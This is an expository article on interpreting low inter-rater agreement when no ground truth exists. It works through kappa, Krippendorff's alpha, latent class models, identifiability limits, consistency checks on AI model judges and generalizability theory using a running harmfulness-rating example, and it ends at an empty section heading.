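# Low Agreement Among Raters Without Ground Truth: Weak Raters or an Ambiguous Construct?

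## The question and the terms it needs

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people or AI models that judge the same items independently reach the same judgments. Doctors measure it when two of them read the same scans, and communication researchers measure it when several readers code the same newspaper articles. AI developers also depend on it, because much of their training and evaluation data consists of labels that someone had to assign, such as whether a comment is toxic or which of two replies is better. A rater is any person or AI model that assigns such a label or score. A model judge is an AI model used as a rater, usually of other models' outputs. The construct is the property that the ratings should capture, such as harmfulness or empathy, and the rubric is the set of written criteria used to turn the construct into labels or scores.

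Many of these tasks have no ground truth, meaning a right answer for each item that someone knows independently of the raters. A biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a scan was a tumor, but no comparable test can settle whether a reply was condescending. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if ground truth were available for every item, nobody would need raters. Agreement is therefore the usual stand-in for quality, and when it is low, somebody has to decide why. The raters may have done poor work, or the construct may be so loosely defined or so disputed that good raters would have disagreed too.

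### A hundred answers and two raters

Suppose that two raters read the same 100 answers from an AI model and mark each one as harmful or not harmful. They work separately, from the same short rubric, with these results:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Rater A: not harmful | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 68 answers. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The most common way to correct for this is Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. The calculation takes three steps.

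1. Observed agreement is (34 + 34) / 100 = 0.68.
2. Chance agreement is the agreement to expect from two raters who label at random but keep their own overall rates. Each rater here marks half the answers as harmful, so both would choose "harmful" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the answers and both would choose "not harmful" on another 0.25. Together that makes 0.50.
3. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance: (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

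Because kappa corrects for chance, the same raw agreement can give different kappas. In *Cohen's Kappa*, Bland constructs a table in which two observers also agree on 68 of 100 items, but each answers "yes" only 20 times. At those rates, they would be expected to agree on 68% of items by chance, so kappa is zero. Bland's formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − pₑ)²)), where p is observed agreement, pₑ chance agreement and n the number of items, gives 0.093 for the harmfulness table. The 95% confidence interval for kappa is therefore wide, from about 0.18 to 0.54.

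Two other coefficients are very common. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, so it works with any number of raters, ordered or numerical scales, and missing data. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes it as the standard measure. For the table above, alpha is 0.363. The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores and estimates the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items. With "harmful" coded as 1 and "not harmful" as 0, it is also 0.36.

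Researchers usually judge whether a value of 0.36 is acceptable by the bands in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", those up to 0.60 "moderate" and those up to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch offered these bands as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified the same patients for multiple sclerosis, and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review, reports that most studies nevertheless use them to interpret kappa.

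Other conventions use different cut-offs. McHugh, writing for clinical laboratories in 2012, regards any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale Using AI-Based Therapeutic Recommendations*, a study of treatment advice for urological cancer, applies the Landis and Koch bands to kappa and a different set to the intraclass correlation, where anything under 0.5 is "poor". By those two standards, the same value of 0.36 for the same harmfulness ratings is both "fair" and "poor". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* sensibly notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. No cut-off explains why the raters disagreed.

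### Deficient raters or an ambiguous construct

However, interpreting an agreement score can introduce an unnoticed assumption about why the raters disagree. McHugh writes that if two raters agree on 80% of items, then 20% of the data is erroneous, because only one of two disagreeing raters can be correct. This holds only if every item has exactly one correct label. The same article quotes Cohen's contrary view: "In the typical situation, there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments." When agreement falls well below chance, McHugh advises researchers to "either retrain raters or redesign the instruments". Those are the right two options, but the advice doesn't include a method for choosing between them.

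Retraining makes sense if the problem is rater deficiency, meaning disagreement that better raters would remove without any change to the task. It comes from a lack of skill, care or consistency. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed about their labeling projects mostly blamed good-faith mistakes, such as those made by a tired rater or by one who judges a text's sentiment from keywords without reading it closely. Model judges can be inconsistent too, since small changes in a prompt's wording can change their labels a great deal. Some deficiency is obvious even without ground truth. As Harvey and colleagues observe, anyone can tell that "strawberry" is the wrong label for a photograph of a tree without knowing the tree's species.

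Redesigning the task makes sense if the problem is construct ambiguity, which is disagreement that remains among competent, careful raters because the construct or the rubric permits more than one answer. It limits how much even highly skilled raters can agree unless the task changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives "high quality" as a typical example, a criterion that leaves each rater to set the standard.

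The diagnosis matters because the remedies have little in common. A team that blames its raters will train them, give them feedback or replace them, perhaps with experts instead of crowdworkers or a stronger model judge instead of a weak one. If the construct is ambiguous, most of that money is wasted, and the team should instead have rewritten the rubric, narrowed the construct or changed how it uses the scores. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), an article on AI in education, gives an example of a changed use: labels with low agreement are a risky basis for estimates that must hold across raters and contexts, but the few items on which raters agreed may still make excellent teaching examples.

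Misdiagnosing the cause of low agreement can harm raters. Harvey and colleagues describe research by Zhang and others (2025) on managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors, rejected the work of large numbers of raters and declined to pay them. Widespread disagreement is more likely to mean that the instructions or the items were inadequate, in which case the next batch of raters will disagree in the same way. The opposite mistake, treating every disagreement as a legitimate difference of opinion, is less visible and excuses careless raters. Training a model to imitate one expert's labels does not help either. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the model may only be learning an unstable convention if experts cannot apply the rubric consistently.

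Deficiency and ambiguity can of course occur together, and the 32 disagreements in the table may well contain some of each.

### What people call ambiguity

"Ambiguity" is itself a loose word. Researchers use it for at least three conditions, and each needs a different repair.

Information is missing when an item leaves out facts that raters must then guess. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text that contains a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that the group it targets has taken up for its own use. Whether the text is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the rater may not know. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) notes in its survey of work on labeling toxic comments that raters fill such gaps in different ways. The definition of hate speech may already be clear in such cases, and the remedy is to tell raters who wrote the text.

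A construct is underdefined when its rubric leaves some cases undecided but raters would accept a rule that decides them. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* also gives an example of this. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", a rater labeling the names in a text can mark "Berlin" as a place or as an organization, since the city's name stands for a government. Hardly anyone has strong feelings about which label to use, so one more line in the guidelines would settle it.

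A contested construct is one that competent raters judge by rival standards, and they would reject a rule that imposed one of those standards. Thomas and colleagues describe a tutor's hint that one experienced educator labels "effective scaffolding" and another labels "giving away the answer". Both educators have read the same transcript and may know equally well what the tutor did, but they disagree about what good teaching is. A rubric could be written to follow one educator's standard, and the other might comply but would still think the labels were wrong.

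Published taxonomies draw these lines in different places. Harvey and colleagues separate instructions that give too little information ("ambiguity") from items that do ("impossibility"), while *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* treats missing context as a special case of an ambiguous labeling template. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a scheme by Sandri and others that distinguishes sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. When they applied it to offensive language, subjectivity was the dominant source of disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which covers judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, puts the most emphasis on sentences with more than one meaning. Such a sentence is a case of missing information if more context would show which meaning the writer intended. The construct is underdefined if the task doesn't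 specify what to do when both readings are possible.

The difference between underdefined and contested constructs is easy to overlook. Harvey and colleagues list the same remedy, better instructions and a refined labeling scheme, both for instructions that say too little and for labels that depend on a rater's values. This is sound advice for "Berlin" but doubtful for the tutor's hint, since new instructions would produce agreement by making some of the educators apply a standard they reject. That can be acceptable, for example when a company wants raters to enforce its own content policy whatever they think of it, but the raters would then be agreeing about the policy.

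Readers also can't tell the kind of ambiguity from the coefficient alone. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), raters scored 11 AI benchmarks on eight dimensions and agreed least on specification, where their scores matched for 8 of the 11 benchmarks, with a kappa of 0.577. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of telling two neighboring levels of the scale apart, and treats it as support for the view that specification is a contested construct. But trouble with two neighboring levels looks more like a sign of an underdefined rubric, and the three mismatches could also be slips.

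*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports a similar pattern but draws a more cautious conclusion. Two judges scored 26 answers to research questions on four criteria. They agreed most (a rank correlation of 0.81) on whether an answer drew together at least two papers, which was the only criterion with a countable definition, and least on the most holistic criterion. We would expect this if vague criteria lower agreement, but the paper does not name concreteness as the cause, because there were only four criteria and they differed in several other ways, including how hard each was to judge.

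### Ceilings that move

The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement that competent raters could reach on a given task with its present rubric and information. Suppose the rubric for harmful answers leaves 20 of the 100 answers open, and each competent rater is equally likely to choose either label on those 20. Two such raters will agree on the other 80 and, on average, on half of the open 20, so the ceiling is 90% agreement, or a kappa of 0.80 if the two labels are equally common overall. A rule that settled 10 of the open cases would raise the ceiling to 95% without any improvement in the raters.

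The information raters have affects the ceiling in the same way. If an answer about drug doses is harmful for a teenager and harmless for a nurse, raters will agree more when they are told who asked. The choice of raters also affects the ceiling, though this is easier to overlook. Educators who all trained in one tradition will agree about the tutor's hint more often than educators from several, so their ceiling is higher even though the construct is no clearer. Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to report who their raters were partly because consensus may reflect either a clear construct or a shared outlook. Estimates of a ceiling therefore depend on these conditions too, and *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) ties its estimate to its own reference ratings and sampling design.

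The claim that a construct is ambiguous is incomplete without specifying the raters, the rubric and the information the raters have. The definition of "competent" also matters, because if a researcher counts only raters who agree with the majority as competent, the ceiling on agreement will be near 100% for any construct.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. Validity is the extent to which it captures the construct. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability only. Hayes and Krippendorff regard reproducibility as the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. They define it as different observers producing the same data, within a tolerable margin, when they follow the same instructions. Poor instructions can still produce reproducible data. Thomas and colleagues imagine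 a rubric that reduces student engagement to raising hands. Observers would agree almost perfectly, but they would all miss quiet students who are paying close attention.

Teams can also give up validity for agreement without quite intending to. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a project that coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The coders could not tell whether an exchange full of interruptions counted as one instance or three, so the team enlarged the stretch of text that received a single code, expecting this to raise agreement. As a result, a claim about a woman that the court heard three times now counted once, though repetition helps such a claim stick in listeners' minds. Several interviewees knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels but felt they needed it for others to accept their data.

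The same thing could happen with the 100 answers. A rule that any answer mentioning a weapon is harmful would bring the two raters close to full agreement, but they would also label a history lesson on the Battle of the Somme as harmful.

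## Why the same agreement figure fits both explanations

An agreement figure can also be low because nearly every item receives the same label or score. Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation all weigh disagreement against how much the labels vary, so they can fall in this case even when the raters are competent and the construct is clear. Researchers should check for this first, because they only need to count how often the raters used each label.

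### Skewed labels and narrow score ranges

Suppose two raters each judge 95% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of the answers (0.95² where both are right, plus 0.05² where both are wrong), whatever share of the answers is harmful. If half of the answers are harmful, kappa is 0.81. If only 3% are harmful, the same raters using the same rubric each mark 7.7% as harmful, chance agreement rises to 85.8%, and kappa drops to 0.33.

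In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five AI models decided whether each of 6,675 malicious prompts asked for working code or only for knowledge. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters, was 0.767 overall. The prompts came from eight collections, and in four of them the majority vote classed more than 99% of prompts as requests for code. Kappa in those four was near zero or slightly negative, although average agreement per prompt ranged from 85.0% to 98.9%. Young and Moody therefore report raw agreement instead of kappa for those four collections.

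Another option is Gwet's AC1, or AC2 for ordered scales, whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. With two labels, this estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers marked harmful. In the 3% example, the estimate is 0.142 and AC1 is 0.89.

The choice of coefficient can reverse a conclusion. Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, had five physicians score 20 hospital discharge summaries on 12 items from 0 to 4. For the items on language and clarity, the same ratings gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02 and an AC2 of 0.88. Medical content had an alpha of 0.49 and an AC2 of 0.72. The physicians therefore agreed least on language according to alpha, but most according to AC2. Nearly all the summaries were well written, with language scores averaging 86.8% of the maximum and a standard deviation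 of only 4.6 points between summaries.

The alpha is more than an artefact, because it correctly shows that the language scores were almost useless for telling one summary from another, which matters to a hospital that wants to find its worst ones. Bentheim and colleagues also warn that the points on the scale may not have been distinct enough, and the physicians had no calibration session. A sample that included some badly written summaries would show whether the physicians can recognize bad writing.

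Narrow ranges lower the intraclass correlation too. If differences between items contribute 3 units of variance and everything else contributes 1, the correlation is 0.75. If the items are more alike and their differences contribute only a third of a unit, it falls to 0.25, though the raters are as precise as before. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (Kara and Işık, 2026), three neurosurgeons rated 90 chatbot answers on a 4-point scale, and 207 of their 270 accuracy ratings (76.7%) were the maximum. The single-rater correlation was 0.250 for accuracy and 0.154 for relevance.

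Kara and Işık attribute the low agreement to both the ceiling effect and the subjectivity of judging relevance and safety. The ceiling effect is probably not the whole explanation. All three chatbots had lower average scores for relevance than for accuracy, so the relevance ratings were less crowded at the top of the scale, yet the surgeons agreed on them less. This is only weak evidence, because the two confidence intervals overlap widely.

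None of this explains the kappa of 0.36 in the harmfulness table, where both raters gave each label to 50 of the 100 answers.

### Two accounts of one table

In the weak-rater account, every answer really is either harmful or harmless, and there are 50 of each. Each rater is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Of the 50 harmful answers, both raters get 32 right (0.8 × 0.8 × 50) and both get 2 wrong (0.2 × 0.2 × 50). Only Rater A is right on 8 of the other 16, and only Rater B is right on the other 8. The counts are the same for the 50 harmless answers. Both raters therefore mark 34 answers as harmful, 32 that are harmful and 2 that are harmless. They also both mark 34 as not harmful, and each rater alone marks 16 as harmful.

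In the no-answer account, the raters are perfect, but the rubric gives a correct label for only 36 of the answers, 18 harmful and 18 harmless. The raters still have to label the other 64, so they each flip a coin, which puts 16 of those answers in each of the four cells. Adding the 18 clear harmful cases and the 18 clear harmless cases to the two cells where the raters agree gives 34, 34, 16 and 16 again.

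Under the first account, better raters could eventually agree on everything. Under the second, the raters have already reached the agreement ceiling of 68%.

Adding a third rater of the same kind doesn't help tell the two explanations apart. When three people choose between two labels, either all three agree or exactly one of the three pairs does. If U is the share of answers with unanimous votes, the average agreement between pairs is therefore (1 + 2U) / 3. Setting this to 0.68 gives U = 0.52, so 68% agreement between pairs always means 52% unanimity. In this example, both explanations also predict the same voting patterns: 26% of answers get three harmful votes, 26% get three harmless votes, and each of the six possible two-to-one patterns occurs on 8%.

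The accounts finally differ when there are four raters:

| Votes from four raters | Weak-rater account | No-answer account |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| Three against one | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Two against two | 15.4% | 24.0% |

Coin flips produce more even splits than raters who are right 80% of the time. With 100 answers, the expected number of even splits is about 24 under the coin-flip explanation and 15 under the other, a gap of roughly 2.4 standard errors. A team with a few hundred answers and four or more raters could reject one of the explanations with some confidence.

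### Why more raters are not enough

Rejecting the weak-rater account does not show that the construct is ambiguous, because it only rules out raters who are equally reliable on every answer. Few people would have believed that raters were, since some answers are surely harder to judge than others.

Suppose instead that all 100 answers have a correct label. The raters always recognize it in 36 cases, but the other 64 are too difficult for them, perhaps because they require a knowledge of pharmacology, and on those they guess. This hard-item account is one of rater deficiency, since a pharmacologist with the same rubric would label those 64 correctly. The votes, however, are the same as in the no-answer account, since a guess about a hard question and a coin flip about an unanswerable one both come out "harmful" half the time. The predictions match for four raters, for forty and for any other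 number:

| Account | Answers with a correct label | Accuracy on those answers | Three raters unanimous | Four raters split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak raters | 100 | 80% | 52% | 15.4% |
| No answer | 36 | 100% | 52% | 24.0% |
| Hard items | 100 | 68% | 52% | 24.0% |

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it predict exactly the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Let p be the chance that a rater from a given pool marks a particular answer as harmful. If raters vote independently, the votes depend only on each answer's p. A larger panel therefore only measures p more accurately. An answer with p = 0.5 may be difficult or undecidable. One with p = 0.2 could be a harmless answer that one rater in five misjudges, a harmful answer that most raters misjudge, or a borderline case on which a minority applies a stricter standard.

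*Unequal Voices* (2025), a study of how language models write about queer people, contains a model of this kind. The model treats a text as ambiguous if nothing in the language indicates the speaker's identity, and assumes that annotators label such texts at random, with a probability of 0.5 for each label. But each text has a true label, "queer" or "non-queer", and annotators guess because the text lacks the information they need to identify it. The equations would be the same if there were no true label.

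Researchers can define ambiguity as the spread of the votes. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes a measure of each item's ambiguity and uses Bayesian statistics to estimate it from a limited number of votes. The measure is useful for finding items that raters dispute. However, it would give the 64 disputed answers the same value whether they were hard to rate or had no correct rating, so it should not be used as evidence that the construct is at fault rather than the raters.

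Knowing which rater gave each answer adds some information. If the 64 answers were contested and each rater applied one of two fixed standards, the same raters would repeatedly vote together, forming two camps. Independent guessing would not produce camps, but they would also appear if half of the raters misread the same sentence in the instructions. The votes alone would not show which camp, if either, was mistaken.

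### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Even so, well-established methods estimate how accurate raters are when nobody knows the right answers. The classic one comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which dealt with errors in patient records. The method is a latent class model, meaning that it treats the true class of each item as a hidden variable.

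1. Start with a rough guess at the true label of each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate an error table for that rater, which records how often they give each label to items of each true class. Estimate how common each class is at the same time.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item, giving more weight to raters who appear more accurate.
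4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

The method can overrule a majority. Suppose two raters with an estimated accuracy of 60% mark an answer as harmful, one with an accuracy of 95% marks it as harmless, and the two classes are equally common. The weight for "harmful" is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018, and the weight for "harmless" is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. The probability that the answer is harmless is therefore 0.152 / (0.018 + 0.152), or about 89%.

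Whether the data can determine the error tables depends partly on how many numbers must be estimated. With two labels, each rater has two unknown rates: how often they mark harmful answers as harmful, and how often they mark harmless answers as harmful. The share of answers that are harmful is also unknown. Two raters therefore have five unknowns, but a two-by-two table contains only three free numbers once its total is fixed. Three raters have seven unknowns and seven free numbers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) confirms that one rater is generally not enough, and that two are not enough without further information.

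In 1980, Hui and Walter found a way to estimate error rates with only two raters. They divided the items into two groups with different shares of positive cases and assumed that each rater's error rates were the same in both. As Hanada and Futami explain, each group gives three equations, one for each rater's rate of positive labels and one for how often both raters label the same item positive. The two groups together give six equations for six unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the share of positive cases in each group.

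Even then, there are always two solutions. Raters who were right 20% of the time would produce exactly the same harmfulness table as raters who were right 80% of the time, because reversing every true label turns one case into the other. Researchers choose between the two by assuming that raters do better than chance, which is seldom controversial but comes from outside the data.

The other two assumptions of basic latent class models matter more here: every item has one true class, and raters' errors are independent once that class is fixed. The first rules out construct ambiguity before the analysis begins. In the no-answer account, the three raters are always right when an item has a right answer and flip coins when it doesn't. The Dawid–Skene method will estimate that they are 80% accurate, because their votes have exactly the same distribution as those of three weak raters. The model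 will also fit perfectly, so the researcher will see no sign of the ambiguity.

In the table, both raters mark an answer as harmful 34% of the time, but they would do so only 25% of the time if their ratings were unrelated. The difference, 0.09, is the covariance between them. The latent class model attributes all of it to the true classes, so it must equal d²m(1 − m), where m is the share of harmful answers and d is the difference between the rates at which a rater marks harmful and harmless answers as harmful. With m = 0.5, d is 0.6, which gives rates of 80% and 20%. In the no-answer account, the 0.09 comes entirely from 36 answers on which both raters were certain, but the model treats it as the result of mediocre accuracy on all 100. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas of this type for three tests and points out that they "clearly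 have no basis" when errors are not independent.

The Hui–Walter method is open to the same mistake. Suppose 50 of the answers come from a cautious AI model and 50 from a reckless one. The raters mark 38% of the first group and 62% of the second as harmful, and agree on 68% of each. If the raters are weak, 30% of the first group and 70% of the second are harmful. If the raters are perfect, each group contains 32 answers with no correct label and 18 clear ones, of which 3 are harmful in the first group and 15 in the second. Both explanations satisfy all six of the method's equations, but the method allows only for the first and reports an accuracy of 80%.

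What counts as an error also depends on whose answer is treated as true. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyzes the same human labels in two ways. When all annotators were judged against one shared ground truth, ambiguity in an item predicted more errors. When each annotator's own self-evaluation was the standard, it predicted fewer (an odds ratio of 0.68). The results are compatible because "error" means something different in each analysis. But a researcher who had run only the first would have concluded that ambiguous items cause people to make errors, which already assumes that each item has a single right answer.

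### Adding difficulty and dependence

An obvious improvement is to let some items be harder than others. Item response models, which come from educational testing, do this by estimating each item's difficulty together with each rater's ability. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) applies them to crowdsourced labels without using the right answers, then compares the results with those answers. One of its tests randomized up to half of the annotators' labels to see how well the method handled bad data.

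That is a good way to check whether a method recovers answers that exist, but not what it does with an item that has no answer. In one common form of these models, the probability that a rater is right is 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the rater's ability and b is how easy the item is. As b approaches zero, this probability approaches 0.5 for raters of any ability. An undecidable item will therefore look like an extremely difficult one, and the researcher will interpret it as difficult because the parameter is named for difficulty.

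Differences in item difficulty also break the assumption that raters' errors are independent, since a hard item is hard for everybody. Medical tests can have the same problem. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, discuss schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection in which a standard stool test often misses light cases. If other tests miss the same cases, the tests' errors are not independent. Raters can also share a misconception, and AI models may make the same mistakes because they resemble one another.

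Statisticians have several models for such dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong one can bias the estimates of how accurate the tests are and how common the disease is. With only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is wrong.

Koukounari and colleagues describe the two main rival models. In a random-effects model, each patient has a hidden trait that varies smoothly across patients and makes every test more or less likely to be positive. In a finite mixture model, the tests always classify some patients correctly but can misclassify the rest. Earlier studies found that the two models produce substantially different estimates of accuracy and are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Few labeling projects have close to ten raters per item.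 Like the hard-item account, the finite mixture model separates clear items from error-prone ones and assumes that the error-prone ones have a true answer.

In the table, the weak-rater and hard-item accounts fit the votes of three raters equally well, but accuracy is 80% under the first and 68% under the second. Even 68% may be too high. If all the raters make the same mistake on 6 of the 36 answers on which they always agree, their accuracy falls to 62%, though their votes stay the same.

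More recent work has not removed this difficulty. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated test results based partly on studies of HIV, leishmaniasis and tuberculosis. Models that included the correct dependencies between pairs of tests did much better than those that assumed independence, but building them required knowing which tests depended on each other. Without that knowledge, a method that considered every pair worked reasonably well if the dependence was confined to either the sick or the healthy, but often failed to converge on a stable answer when the pattern was more complicated. Okkaoglu and colleagues also cite evidence that the usual checks for poor fit do not reliably show which tests depend on each other. That knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as the biology of the tests or, for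 raters, how they were recruited and trained.

### What logic alone can establish

Even without the assumptions about independence and difficulty, we know that two experts who disagree about a question cannot both be right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) starts from this fact in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*. If the experts agree, they may both be right or both be wrong.

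If each of the 100 answers has one correct label, exactly one rater is right about each of the 32 disputed answers. If both are right about the other 68, they have given 168 correct labels out of 200, so their average accuracy is at most 84%. It could be as low as 16% if they were both wrong every time they agreed.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build alarms for model judges. One example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges decide which of two chatbot replies is better or call a tie. The graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. The method uses only how often each grader chose each of the three labels, and checks all 351 ways the correct answers could be divided among those labels. In every case, at least one grader must have been right less than half the time on at least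 one label. The later paper puts the threshold at about 46%. The alarm can't identify which grader is at fault, and it would never go off if both made the same mistakes.

The alarm's guarantee also depends on an answer key existing. Strictly, the alarm proves that no answer key exists under which both graders meet the required standard. Corrada-Emmanuel is explicit that this may be because there is no answer key, and that logic cannot settle the matter. Corrada-Emmanuel sensibly suggests that researchers who build an answer key from experts who disagree should report how accurate those experts could have been if the key is correct. "The experts agreed 80% of the time" then becomes a claim about competence with its main assumption stated.

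Many developers only want to know which AI model is better, so they may need only the models' order, not their true scores. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what can be inferred from model judges' scores when the true scores exist but are unknown. With two scoring levels, such as pass and fail, the true pass rates generally can't be determined, even with infinite data. If a judge passes 60% of one model's answers and 50% of another's, the true rates could be 60% and 50% if the judge makes no errors, or 67% and 33% if the judge passes 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. The order is the same either way, provided that the judge has the same error rates for both models and is more likely to pass good answers than bad ones.

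With three or more levels, even the order can be impossible to identify under similar assumptions. This is a problem for the 4- and 5-point scales that many evaluations use. Vossler and colleagues respond by stating their assumptions as prior probabilities and checking how much the rankings change when they vary those priors. But the analysis assumes an agreed scale, so it cannot help decide whether the scale itself is ambiguous.

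### Evidence that could break the tie

The most direct remedy is to find out the true answer for some of the items. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarizes follow-up work in which Albert and Dodd found that knowing the answers for a small percentage of cases made their accuracy estimates insensitive to how they assumed the tests depended on each other. Koukounari and colleagues also recommend collecting some known answers, especially where a disease is rare.

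For the harmfulness ratings, a team could ask pharmacologists to check a random selection of the answers about drug doses. The selection needs to include answers the raters disagreed on, because most raters will do well on easy ones. If the raters do badly on the disputed answers, they lack knowledge. Good results on dose questions are weak evidence that the same raters are right about insults or political persuasion, where there may be no fact for an outside expert to check.

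Without known correct labels, researchers have to change something and see which disagreements disappear. They can ask each rater to judge the same answers again. Someone who guesses will often choose a different label the second time, while someone with a firm standard will usually repeat the first. This separates guessing from a contested construct, but it will not separate difficult answers from undecidable ones, because people may guess about both.

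To tell the two accounts apart, the team has to improve the raters without changing the rubric or the information, for example by giving them more time or choosing people with more expertise. Votes on the 64 disputed answers should then move toward a single label if the hard-item account is right, and stay evenly split if the no-answer account is right. A new rule that settles the open cases would instead bring agreement in the no-answer account and do little for raters who lack knowledge of pharmacology. In practice, the two kinds of change are hard to separate, because a training session that explains how to handle borderline answers also adds a rule to the rubric.

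## Splitting rating variance into its sources

An agreement coefficient combines several kinds of disagreement in one number. One rater may be stricter than another about everything, two equally strict raters may differ over particular answers, and any rater may score the same answer differently on another day. Generalizability theory is a statistical framework for measuring these separately. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues wrote the defining account in 1972. Older test theory divided each score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that error into its sources, as Brennan (2003) explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*.

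### A rating as a sum

Suppose several people rate the same answers on more than one occasion. The theory treats each rating as an overall average plus four departures from it:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + item-by-rater interaction + occasion noise

The item effect is how far an answer's average score lies above or below the overall average, and the rater effect is the same for a rater's average. The interaction is how much higher or lower a rater consistently scores a particular answer than those two effects predict. Occasion noise is the variation in a rater's scores for the same answer from one time to the next.

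If these effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

σ²(rating) = σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(item × rater) + σ²(occasion)

Each term on the right is a variance component. For a team that wants to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, the item component is the signal, and the others are sources of disagreement.

Here three raters score four answers for harmfulness from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
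|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Political satire | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Insult | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Diet advice | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The decomposition takes four steps.

1. Find the main effects by subtracting the overall average of 5. The item effects are 0, 0, +2 and −2, and the rater effects are +1, 0 and −1.
2. Find what the main effects leave over. Rater A's predicted score for the drug answer is 5 + 0 + 1 = 6, but the actual score is 8, which leaves +2. Raters B and C each leave −1 on that answer. On the satire, the leftovers are −2, +1 and +1, and on the last two answers they are all zero.
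3. Turn each set of effects into a mean square, which is the sum of the squared effects, times the number of ratings behind each one, divided by the number of effects that are free to vary. This gives 3 × 8 / 3 = 8 for items, 4 × 2 / 2 = 4 for raters and 12 / 6 = 2 for the leftovers.
4. Correct for the leftovers, which would make the averages differ a little even if all the answers were equally harmful. The item component is (8 − 2) / 3 = 2, the rater component is (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5, and the leftover component is 2.

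The total variance is 4.5, of which items contribute 44%, raters 11% and the leftover component 44%. The intraclass correlation for a single rater is the item share, 0.44. If the team only wants to rank the answers, a rater's general strictness doesn't matter, and the correlation rises to 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.50. Averaging the three raters' scores divides the leftover component by three and raises the correlation to 0.75, although the raters still disagree about the drug answer as much as before.

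The leftover component combines the interaction with occasion noise, and scores from a single session can't separate them. The raters have to score the answers again, perhaps a week later. If they all repeat their first scores exactly, there is no occasion noise, and the entire leftover component of 2 is interaction. Suppose instead that every score moves by two points, so that Rater A now gives the drug answer a 6, while B and C give it a 6 and a 5. Half the squared difference between a rater's two scores for an answer estimates the variance between occasions, which here is 2² / 2 = 2. Occasion noise then accounts for the entire leftover component, and Rater A's apparent disagreement with the others about drug doses was temporary.

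### Level, pattern and occasion noise

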